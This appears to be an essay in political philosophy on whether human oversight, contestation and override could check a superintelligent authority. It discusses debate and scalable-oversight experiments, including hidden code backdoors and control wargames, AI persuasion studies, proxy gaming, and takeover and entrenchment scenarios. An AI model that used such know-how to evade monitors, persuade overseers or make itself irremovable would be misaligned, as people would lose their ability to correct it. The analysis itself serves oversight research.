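Lovett and Pettit count a group as able to interfere if its members know how they would get together to form a plan. A superintelligence wouldn't need to get together with anyone, and it would be exceptionally good at planning. So even with no plan against people, it would be more able to attack them than the two strangers are to attack the runner. Pettit says the people can do only what a few ready-made plans allow, but he can't say that of a superintelligence.

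Dividing the superintelligence into many copies would not necessarily help. If the copies had the same goals and reasoned in the same way, each could predict what the others wanted and what plan they would think of, so they could coordinate without discussion, like the customers in the café. They would have a coordination problem like the strangers' only if their goals differed or they had reason to mistrust one another.

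Simpson acknowledges in a footnote on Kramer that giants are a special case. He writes that republican freedom is possible, other things being equal, if there are no gentle giants, "as is true for us", or if the state can protect the little people from the giant, as in Lilliput. A superintelligence might be the first real giant. The third premise of Rost's argument depends on whether people could restrain it, which is an open question. People would find it difficult to coordinate because they would need to know that others would join in resisting it and to agree on how, and they have no memories of having done so before.

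Gädeke's account is harder to apply. She traces domination to hierarchies that societies produce, so she could say that Rost's authority, with its legal powers, dominated people. Sparrow's superintelligence might have only overwhelming strength. On her account, that might be an extreme version of the mugger's opportunity, although an opportunity that never ended would be hard to distinguish from mastery. If her account can't count the superintelligence's power as domination, its conditions for domination seem too demanding.

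Republicans can therefore call a superintelligence's power domination without implying that everybody dominates everybody, but only once the system exists and has that power. Pettit distinguishes the possibility that an existing agent will interfere with you from the possibility that such an agent will come along, and only the first is domination. A superintelligence that nobody has built dominates no one, so Sparrow's argument is a warning against creating a master. Pettit holds that people should worry about future domination in proportion to its probability, so republicans also need to estimate that probability when they decide whether to allow the system.

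Simpson, a critic of republicanism, concludes from the impossibility argument that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. If he is right, the fact that our freedom would depend on a friendly superintelligence's virtue is no special objection to it. He could still object to depending on a single will. Suppose a mob needs ten members, and each has a one in ten chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, while a single agent with the same disposition has a one in ten chance of turning hostile and needs no one else. Real mobs are much more common than this calculation suggests, because hatred spreads from one person to another, but some of the people a mob needs may still refuse to help.

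An obedient AI system could give a human ruler the same advantage. The master eager to attack the slave can do nothing until one of the others joins him, and a tyrant likewise needs willing soldiers, clerks and informers. If a machine would do all their work on command, whoever commanded it could interfere with people without persuading anyone to help. That ruler would dominate people even if the machine had no will of its own and he was no cleverer than they were.

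## Monitoring a party that knows more

People can check a power only if somebody can judge what it does. They often judge those more capable than themselves. Patients notice whether a surgeon has cured them, voters dismiss finance ministers who know far more economics than they do, and jurors with no scientific training choose between forensic scientists who contradict each other. Rost assumes, however, that judging a superintelligence would take abilities close to its own. Whether that is right depends on how patients, voters and jurors manage to judge experts, and on whether the same methods would work on a party that no human could match.

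### How laypeople judge experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe when they disagree. She has no opinion on the subject that she trusts, and she can't become an expert before she has to choose. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that her trust must then be blind. Goldman replies that she may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. He lists five places where she might find them:

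- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- other experts' assessments of the two, including the qualifications they have awarded;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Many of the claims experts argue from are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true and may not even understand them. So she can rarely accept a conclusion because she has followed the argument for it, but she can watch how the experts debate. If Dr Hall answers every point and Dr Reed repeatedly has no reply, the novice may infer that Hall knows the subject better and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning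 the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he and his successors look at the experts rather than the issue because training gives experts a large advantage, and a novice who tries to settle the issue herself is unlikely to do it well.

Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a surveyor says that a roof is unsafe, and that surveyors like him say this about 80 per cent of unsafe roofs and 20 per cent of safe ones. His opinion is four times as likely if the roof is unsafe as if it is safe. An owner who started with an open mind should now be 80 per cent confident that it is unsafe. If an equally reliable surveyor inspects the roof for himself and agrees, the ratio rises to 16 to 1 and her confidence to 94 per cent. But if he signs whatever his colleague writes, he would have agreed either way, and she should stay at 80 per cent. In Goldman's general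 form, Y's belief in a hypothesis H adds something to X's only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y doesn't have to ignore X to meet this condition. He could read X's report, look for mistakes that X might have missed, and find none.

Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of people on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general. One reason he may be right is that people can have good grounds for choosing which expert to follow. When they do, the size of an expert's following is some evidence of that expert's reliability.

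Experts' interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can find out who paid for a report without knowing any pharmacology. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the other experts she might consult have it too.

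Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can use them even if she couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be easy for everyone later. In 2000 most people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have knowledge that other people lack. Novices can also see a mechanic's repair work on a broken engine, and an expert who has proved herself in this way can vouch for the people she trains. But a juror seldom has the chance to look up a witness's record.

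### Judging a party without human peers

Goldman's novice wants to know which expert is more competent. People under a superior authority would already know that it was more competent than they were, but would want to know whether it was using its competence in their interests. Most of Goldman's evidence would be of little help in judging that.

Suppose the treaty verifier in Rost's case accuses a country of hiding a laboratory and answers every objection the human inspectors raise. This would confirm what the watching governments already accepted, that the verifier knows more than the inspectors. They still could not safely infer that the laboratory exists, because a system so much better at arguing might also have won if it had argued the opposite.

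The system would have no equally expert peers to agree or disagree with it. A thousand copies of it would add no evidence if they all made the same mistakes. Less capable checkers could still add some, because Goldman's condition requires independence, not equal ability. For example, a weak inspector might raise the alarm at 60 per cent of real laboratories and 40 per cent of innocent sites. If he reaches his view without relying on the system's, his agreement multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 1.5.

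Human examiners could test the system on problems whose answers they knew, though they could not certify it as a medical school certifies doctors, by confirming that it had mastered their own methods. The governments might secretly build a few mock laboratories and see whether the system reported them, and whether it also reported harmless factories, such as those making soap. This would measure how well it found the kinds of laboratories people know how to build, provided it treated the tests like any other case.

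Evidence about interests would be easiest to gather about the people behind the system. Journalists could find out which company built it, who paid for it and who could alter it. The system's own aims would be harder to establish, since it would have no salary or shareholdings to investigate. Its track record would be useful where everyone could eventually see the results, as with a predicted eclipse or a repaired engine, but much less useful where the system claimed to have prevented something.

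### Inspections and complaints

Legislatures face a version of the novice's problem, because government agencies know more about their work than legislators do. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways to handle this. In what they called police-patrol oversight, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse the agency and seek a remedy. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) gives examples of both from the United States. An example of police-patrol oversight is the questioning of agency heads about their budgets by congressional subcommittees every year. An example of fire-alarm oversight is Congress's response in 2014, when news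 organisations and an inspector general reported that veterans had waited a long time for care at some government medical facilities and that some had died waiting.

According to Magazinnik's lecture slides, *The Bureaucracy*, McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators who want to be re-elected will prefer alarms to inspections, because other people then do most of the watching and the complaints show which problems voters care about. A Congress that holds few inspections may therefore still be doing its duty. Magazinnik also cites an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter that agencies respond to the procedures their overseers create and can use procedures of their own to get their way.

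Pettit's contestatory citizens mostly work as fire alarms, while his auditors and inspectorates work as patrols. Patrols cope well with large volumes of decisions. If the condominium's more capable manager makes 5,000 decisions a week and 1 per cent are bad, an auditor who examines 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad decision. If she recognises only half of the bad decisions she sees, she can examine 600 and have the same chance of catching one. But if she can't recognise any, examining all 5,000 won't help. Random samples also tend to miss harm that no single decision causes, such as the damage from the manager's heating schedule.

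Alarms can work without anyone understanding the decision that did the harm, as long as the people it harmed can tell that something is wrong. The veterans knew they were waiting, whether or not they knew how the hospitals managed their lists. Hunger or imprisonment would set off such alarms however clever the authority was, though someone would then have to find out whether the authority was to blame. But if it harmed people in ways they could not recognise, there would be no complaint to investigate.

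Legislators who receive a complaint still have to decide whether to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways legislators can learn what an expert agency has done, each with a drawback. They can monitor the agency directly, but this takes so much time that there is little point in delegating the work. They can ask the agency, which has the information but may not want to share it. Or they can ask an informed third party, who may want to mislead them. Lupia and McCubbins argue that legislators can make up for not knowing the subject by knowing people's motives. If they know that an informant has no reason to lie, they can believe her without understanding how she knows.

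Their model represents policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the legislature's ideal policy is 0.3 and the present policy is 0.5. The legislature would gain from any proposal between 0.1 and 0.5. It doesn't know where the agency's proposal lies, but an interest group does.

- If the group's ideal is 0.35, it gains from proposals between 0.2 and 0.5. The legislature gains from all of these too, so it can safely accept whatever the group sincerely supports.
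- If the group's ideal is 0.9, it gains only from proposals above 0.5, which would make the legislature worse off. It then has a motive to misdescribe them, and the legislature can rely on its word only if lying would cost the group more than it stood to gain.

Lupia and McCubbins assume that the legislature can still reward and punish the agency. Delegation then amounts to abdication if and only if the agency has so much hidden knowledge that legislators can't tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. This condition is close to Rost's definition of radical asymmetry, but Lupia and McCubbins think well-designed institutions can usually prevent it. They complain that earlier scholars simply assumed an answer to the disputed question of whether legislatures can adapt to expertise, and the same complaint applies to Rost's third premise.

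Rost could reply that their remedy needs an informed third party and knowledge of motives, and that a superintelligence might take away both. Perhaps no human would be well enough informed, and Rost expects the agent to understand its overseers far better than they understand it, which reverses the usual relationship. But the people a decision affects would still know how their own lives were going, so they would be informed third parties on that subject at least.

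Overseers who can punish but judge badly may do more harm than those who can't punish at all. Gersen and Stephenson (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, point out that even fully rational citizens will sometimes reward a bad action over a good one if they lack information. For instance, a governor may know that a river won't flood, while voters who can't read the forecasts would mistake inaction for negligence. If she fears losing office, she will build a useless flood wall. A superintelligence that wanted its mandate renewed would face the same pressure to do whatever looked best to people who could not judge its actions.

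### Why checking can be easier than doing

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 by trial means dividing by one number after another, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes a single multiplication. With numbers many hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the answer in a human lifetime, though the same computer could check it in a moment.

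The advantage depends on what people want to check. A head teacher can confirm that a timetable has no clashes by reading through it. She can't confirm that it is the best possible timetable just by reading it, because she would have to rule out a better one among all the alternatives. Similarly, a superior authority might be able to prove that its plan met every requirement people had set, but they still wouldn't know whether it had passed over a plan that suited them better.

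People can sometimes check a claim even when they lack the sense or skill on which it rests. Suppose that Anna is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Ben says that one is red and the other green, and she suspects that he is making it up. She can test him as follows:

1. Anna holds up a ball in each hand, so that Ben can see which is where.
2. She puts the balls under the table and tosses a coin that Ben can't see. If it lands heads she swaps the balls, and if it lands tails she leaves them as they were.
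3. She holds them up again, and Ben says whether she swapped them.

If Ben can see a difference, he will be right every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, so he has a one in two chance of being right in each round and a 1/2^*k* chance of being right in all *k* rounds. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

Anna never sees the difference and never learns which ball is red. She doesn't have to trust Ben, because the test works just as well if he is a liar. But it proves only that he can tell the balls apart. He might be using a scratch on one of them, so Anna has to rule out other differences before she concludes anything about colour.

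Computer scientists call a procedure like this an interactive proof. A weak verifier questions a much stronger prover and ends up with good reason to believe the prover's claim. Such proofs need three things:

- a precise question with a right answer;
- a rule, which the verifier can apply without help, for telling whether the prover has passed;
- random choices that the prover can't predict (if Ben could see the coin, he would pass with two identical balls).

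The question "Does this decision serve our interests?" seldom qualifies. Suppose a superintelligence recommends closing a town's hospital and enlarging another one twenty miles away. Whether this serves the residents depends on how they weigh longer journeys against better surgery, and on what would have happened to the old hospital. They have no rule for marking the system's answer as right or wrong. They also can't do what Anna did, because the hospital closes only once and they can't secretly switch between two versions of the decision to see whether the system notices.

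Narrower questions can come much closer to qualifying. To find out whether a benefits system discriminates between ethnic groups, testers could send it pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, choosing at random which name went on which form. They would not need to understand the system's reasoning. The test could reveal favouritism, but not whether the benefits were generous enough. Such tests are therefore more useful to a republican, who wants to be able to object when a decision serves a special interest, than to someone who wants to know whether a policy was the best available.

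### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method that might work for less precise questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which has the better case. Suppose one system says the condominium's roof will damage the foundations and the other says it won't. The second system challenges the step that seems weakest in the first's argument, perhaps the claim that rainwater is reaching the north wall. They argue about that until the dispute comes down to whether one patch of wall is damp, which a surveyor can check with a meter. The judge never has to assess the whole argument, because each system has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

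*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory behind this proposal. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides debate perfectly, a judge with limited time can get right answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check alone. But perfect debaters might need an impossible amount of time. Work published in 2024 on "doubly-efficient" debate showed that, for some problems, both the prover and the verifier can finish in a reasonable time.

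When debaters keep dividing a claim into smaller ones, an honest debater may know that the argument contains an error but be unable to say where. In prover-estimator debate, one system divides up the claim and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The 2025 paper that introduced the method gives conditions under which such debates remain sound, meaning roughly that a false claim doesn't win. These theorems are about idealised debaters, and they don't establish that human judges would recognise the decisive step, or that an argument about hospitals would come down to a question as easy to settle as whether a wall is damp.

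Experiments have used weaker AI models in place of human judges. According to *The Oversight Game*, a 2024 study of weak language models judging strong ones found that oversight works in some conditions but breaks down when the capability gap is too large.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the odds change with the gap. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary. For each game, they gave every model two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for its play as overseer and one for its play as adversary. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* the adversary's, the overseer's chance of winning is

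*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary wins half the time. It wins 36 per cent of the time when it is 100 points behind, 24 per cent when it is 200 behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 behind.

Engels and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a particular game at all, and that above this minimum its skill rises in a straight line with general ability until it plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, although the weaker models fitted it less well. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. A gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

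| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the player secretly working against them | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | The judge, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector detects a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides, the adversary more | 10.0% |
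| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI system under control in a role-played story | The monitor, but hardly the adversary | 9.4% |

Debate looks the most promising because stronger debaters did not get better at beating the judge, presumably since each faced an equally strong opponent. Stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions and about the same on the fourth. The 51.7 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side in a single debate by tossing a coin would be right half the time.

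In Backdoor Code, stronger adversary models did better mainly because the programs they altered were more likely to work. When an altered program worked, a stronger model was no more likely than a weaker one to get it past the inspector. So a party's advantage in general ability need not give it an equal advantage at concealment.

### Overseers in a chain

Given the success rates in the table, overseers can work in a chain. People start with a weak AI system they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger system and use it to oversee the next. Smaller steps improve the odds at each stage, but every stage has to succeed.

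Suppose that the gap in general ability is 500 points, that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game, and that the game gives overseers a 200-point head start. An overseer who faces the strongest system directly is 300 points behind and, by the formula, has a 15 per cent chance of winning. With two steps of 250 points, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins about 43 per cent of the time, but both must win, which happens 18 per cent of the time. With three steps, each overseer has a slight advantage, but the chance that all three win falls to 16 per cent, so adding overseers helps only up to a point.

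Engels and colleagues found that even in Debate, oversight would fail nearly half the time at a 400-point gap, and that success rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. For comparison, they mention that American regulators require the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

These results don't establish what would happen with a superintelligence, or even with the best models of 2026. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later models have far surpassed. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their hidden faults were simpler than real ones, that acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping, and that their version of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other. The adversaries were also trying to win, so the success rates don't apply to a system that is sincerely trying to serve people.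 Rost assumes a sincere system, but his argument is about what people could check, and they would have to allow for the possibility that the system was insincere.

These games also differ from government in a way that a better experiment would not remove. The researchers could measure how often a judge was right because they already had the correct answers. If a judge heard two AI systems debate whether the town should lose its hospital, nobody would have a correct answer to check hers against. Success on questions with known answers is some evidence that she would do well on others, but it is weaker evidence where the residents' own priorities are part of the question.

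*The Oversight Game* points out that debate makes the human a passive judge. Its model treats her as an active player, and the paper proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees under certain structural conditions. Contestatory control also needs people to be active. A resident who may only decide between the cases that two systems put to her can't raise an objection that both leave out, unless she has an advocate, human or artificial, to raise it for her.

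### Reading and measuring models in 2026

Monitors would depend less on debates and track records if they could look inside a system and see why it had made a decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. According to Rost, their methods now work on models in commercial use, but they pick out individual features and don't explain decisions. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with a particular topic or idea. Knowing that a planning officer had traffic in mind when she rejected an application would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether traffic was her reason, or whether it was a good one. Better tools may help when a system's reasoning is only hidden from monitors, but not when monitors couldn't understand it even if they saw it.

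Evaluators therefore rely heavily on tests of what models can do, and these tests become harder to construct as models improve. METR, for example, has trouble measuring time horizons above 16 hours. To measure longer ones, evaluators need tasks that would occupy an expert for days or weeks, a sound estimate of how long the work takes, and a way to mark the result, all of which require more expert labour as models get better. Yet a high score would show only what a model could do, and someone subject to Rost's authority would want to know what it had done and for whose benefit.

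Rost also cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models, and a formal result about systems that people reward using a proxy for what they want. A sufficiently capable system can exploit the difference between the proxy and the real goal. Human institutions have the same problem. For example, a hospital told to shorten its waiting list may delay adding patients to it. An inspector who sees only the length of the list will miss the delay, but the patients will know they are still waiting.

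## Challenging a party that can resist or persuade

Patients whose hospital keeps them off its official waiting list can complain, and an inspector can confirm that they are right. But the complaint gets them treated sooner only if someone can make the hospital change. If a superior authority ran the hospital, people might know exactly what it had done wrong and still be unable to correct it.

### The right to stop and the ability to stop

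A formal override is a legal right to suspend, reverse or end what an authority does, and a practical override is the ability to actually do so. A court may have the right to order a fugitive back to prison but no means of catching him. Soldiers who surround a parliament can stop it from meeting even though they have no right to.

Under the test of corrigibility that Rost applies, identifiable human institutions must have the authority to override the system, and using that authority must not require abilities they lack. An emergency stop that only the system knew how to operate safely would therefore fail. Voting to dissolve an authority seems to pass because it takes almost no ability, but the vote achieves nothing if the authority can defeat the people who try to carry it out, talk the voters out of it beforehand, or make itself too useful to lose.

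### Resistance

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on an online forum, describes a scenario in which the head of a superintelligence project at DARPA, the American military's research agency, decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats it. Congress orders the agency to hand the system over, and the agency refuses. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the system chose to let it. The system in this scenario obeys orders, so the people's new master is the human who controls it.

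Readers of the essay replied that great superiority has often failed to secure political control. The United States had overwhelming military strength in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable government. Running a society requires the cooperation of many people, and members of an organisation that seizes power may defect, leak its plans or sabotage them. Data centres also depend on their host country for electricity and staff.

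These comments come from a forum rather than a study of occupations, but they give a good reason not to infer political control from military strength. They help the republican less than they seem to, because people who can deny a superior power what it wants may still have no way to contest what it does to them. American forces could not make Afghans support the government that Washington preferred, but they could bomb a village, and the villagers were exposed to that power whether or not the occupation eventually failed.

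The American forces also relied on interpreters, local police and taxpayers at home, and a system that could do all these people's work would not need their consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that security forces tie governments to their people in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers, and the soldiers may refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both ties, and automated surveillance might let a state break up a protest before it had properly started. Even without superintelligence, a government with obedient machines of fairly ordinary ability could be much harder to resist than the governments people have overthrown.

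The comment about electricity is more useful, because whoever supplies the power can cut it off. That gives people a practical override as long as the system can't replace the supplier and the supplier is willing to act.

### Persuasion

A party able to defeat any opposition might never need to if it could persuade people not to oppose it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a partner who argued for it. They were randomly assigned a human or an AI partner and were not told which. A control group chatted about something non-political.

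AI partners moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders moved it less than the AI did, even though most had time to prepare and the best could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
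| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

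The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

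When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody argued the other side. The experiments show that models far short of superintelligence can already change people's minds, at least for a while, more effectively than the best human persuaders tested, but they don't show that a government could use AI to keep a population permanently content.

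A party can be persuasive without interfering. In his handbook chapter, Pettit counts an option as misrepresented if someone is misled about whether it is available or what it is like. Unlike some other philosophers, he also holds that an agent interferes only if it does so knowingly. Suppose the retired teacher means to appeal against her £10,000 bill, and the building's AI manager wants her to drop it.

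- If it shows her genuine photographs of rotten beams and she changes her mind, it has not interfered.
- If it tells her that the deadline has passed, knowing that it hasn't, it misleads her about whether she can appeal at all.
- If it pretends that an appeal would leave the building uninsured, it misleads her about what appealing involves.
- If it sends her forty true statements, arranged so that she will overlook the one that matters, it probably interferes too, because Pettit's account covers manipulating how a person understands an option.
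- If it passes on a false report that it believes, she is misinformed, but it has not interfered.

The manager dominates the teacher if it could deceive her at will, even if it never does. A finding that Hackenburg and colleagues mention only briefly therefore matters more here than the shifts in opinion. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People who can't tell when someone is misleading them can't check a power to mislead them themselves, and would have to rely on fact-checkers or on the people who build and run the system.

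*Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) requires people's influence over government to be unconditioned, and persuasion threatens this condition too. An authority might obey every successful challenge and still determine which challenges people made through what it told them. Their control would then depend on its willingness to leave their opinions alone. This would be true even if the authority had so far used only honest arguments, because only its own honesty would prevent it from using dishonest ones.

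An authority that people consult every day would have many more opportunities to persuade them than a partner in a single conversation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. A check before launch might show that no single answer could do much harm, but the harm an answer can do grows with the user's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they found.

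### Dependence

People may be able to switch a system off and want to, but leave it running because they can't manage without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it, which leaves them with much less effective control than their formal power suggests.

A rough calculation shows how much an authority could get away with. Let *H* be the harm that people would avoid by overriding it, *C* the cost of the override, and *p* the probability, on their evidence, that the harm is real. Overriding is worthwhile only if

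*pH* > *C*.

Suppose an AI system runs a region's hospitals, and shutting it down would cost £400 million in cancelled operations and confusion. Even if people were certain that it was doing harm, they would have reason to tolerate any harm below £400 million. If they were only 50 per cent sure, that threshold would rise to £800 million. Poor monitoring and dependence therefore make each other worse. People could lower both thresholds by keeping trained staff, an independent fallback system and a tested handover procedure. If these cut the cost of a shutdown to £20 million, people would have reason to tolerate only harm below £20 million, or £40 million if they were 50 per cent sure.

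When a system is expensive to override, it can do the most harm unchecked if that harm falls on a few people. If the system wrongly closes a clinic and costs 2,000 people £10 million between them, the rest of the region has little reason to spend £400 million on overriding it. Pettit wants each citizen to have an equal share in control, but an override that only a catastrophe could justify gives those 2,000 people almost none. A power to reverse single decisions would serve them better, if they could identify the decision that harmed them.

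Being needed by the powerful can also protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems came to do most of the work and generate most of the revenue, citizens would lose this leverage even if no one seized power. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law was. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

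The leverage matters for contestation because people need so little to use it. Workers on strike don't have to understand their employer's accounts or persuade a tribunal, as long as they are hard to replace.

Attempts to restore people's position may weaken it in another way. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also consider laws that require human oversight or limit what AI systems may own. They expect these laws to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a law costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt such laws may fall behind those that don't.

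The thesis is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. A long interruption would give people time to recover skills and rebuild institutions. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive some loss of a state's dependence on its citizens, although Norway still taxes its citizens heavily. The thesis does establish that people can lose practical control while keeping every formal right.

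### Mandates that grow by consent

A series of sensible votes could make an authority impossible to remove, even though nobody would sensibly vote for that outcome directly. Of the ways Rost thinks a limited mandate might expand, ordinary delegation by a legislature is the hardest to object to, because every step has democratic authority behind it. The rule that a higher level of government may take over only what lower levels have shown they can't do offers little protection, because a system that is better at nearly everything will satisfy it nearly every time.

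Suppose the region first lets the system dispatch ambulances. The system does this so well that the council adds hospital beds the next year, then staffing, then the budget. After each vote, the people who used to do the work retire or find other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so the skills may begin to disappear before the next vote. Each time, the council compares the service with and without the system and chooses the better one. It never votes on whether the region should lose the ability to change its mind, because that loss is a side effect of the other votes.

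Rost matches each kind of expansion with a remedy. Constitutional limits that are hard to amend would slow voluntary delegation. Rules agreed before a crisis would govern what the system may do during it, and an independent body would settle disputes about the limits of the system's mandate. The example also suggests requiring the council to estimate what it would take to reclaim a job before giving it away, so that the council could see the loss while there was still time to avoid it.

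### Checks that ask little of the challenger

Three constitutional devices look promising against a party that would win most arguments, because they don't require people to show that a decision was wrong, as an ordinary challenge does. A fixed term ends an authority's power on a set date, whatever its record. A lapse clause ends that power unless people renew it, so they can stop the authority by doing nothing. A veto that needs no reasons lets people refuse a proposal without winning an argument about it.

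Roman dictators were appointed for no more than six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Rost attributes the success of this fixed-term arrangement to three facts about the dictator: he was not vastly more capable than other Romans, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down and could make him do so, and his reputation and career would suffer if he stayed in office. Where such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to last. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's argument that these powers increasingly became a normal way to govern in the twentieth century, and John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's finding that constitutions on the Roman model make them easier to grant than to take back.

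A deadline spares people the work of noticing, understanding, arguing about and judging a wrong, but somebody still has to enforce it. In Rome, Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken the city, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit on dictatorships was still easy to understand, but soldiers now looked to their generals for land and pay, and nobody except the soldiers could make a general resign.

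A lapse clause can partly enforce itself if what lapses is something the authority needs. For example, a hospital system's access to patient records and bank accounts might expire every year unless the council issued new credentials. This would work only as long as the system could not forge the credentials or get what it needed elsewhere. Renewal could also become a formality, since a council that can't run the hospitals without the system will always renew. The council might guard against this by running the hospitals with the system switched off for one week a year, which would test the fallback and keep people in practice.

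Persuasion is also a danger when legislators vote on renewal. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. If 60 of 100 legislators opposed renewal, talked to the system the night before the vote and changed their minds at the same rate, about 29 would switch and the motion would pass with 69 votes. Legislators are probably harder to persuade than paid volunteers. The effect wore off within a year, but that would not help legislators who had to vote the next morning.

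In the same experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. Legislators could therefore defend themselves by limiting how much the system may submit before a vote, as courts limit written arguments and speaking time. A more capable system might find other ways to persuade within the limit, and the limit would also keep out useful information.

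A veto can be valid without reasons. In many countries, for example, a competent adult may refuse an operation without explaining why. The surgeon knows far more than the patient and may be right that refusing is foolish, but she can't operate without consent, even if she wins the argument. A town could have a similar right to refuse the closure of its hospital.

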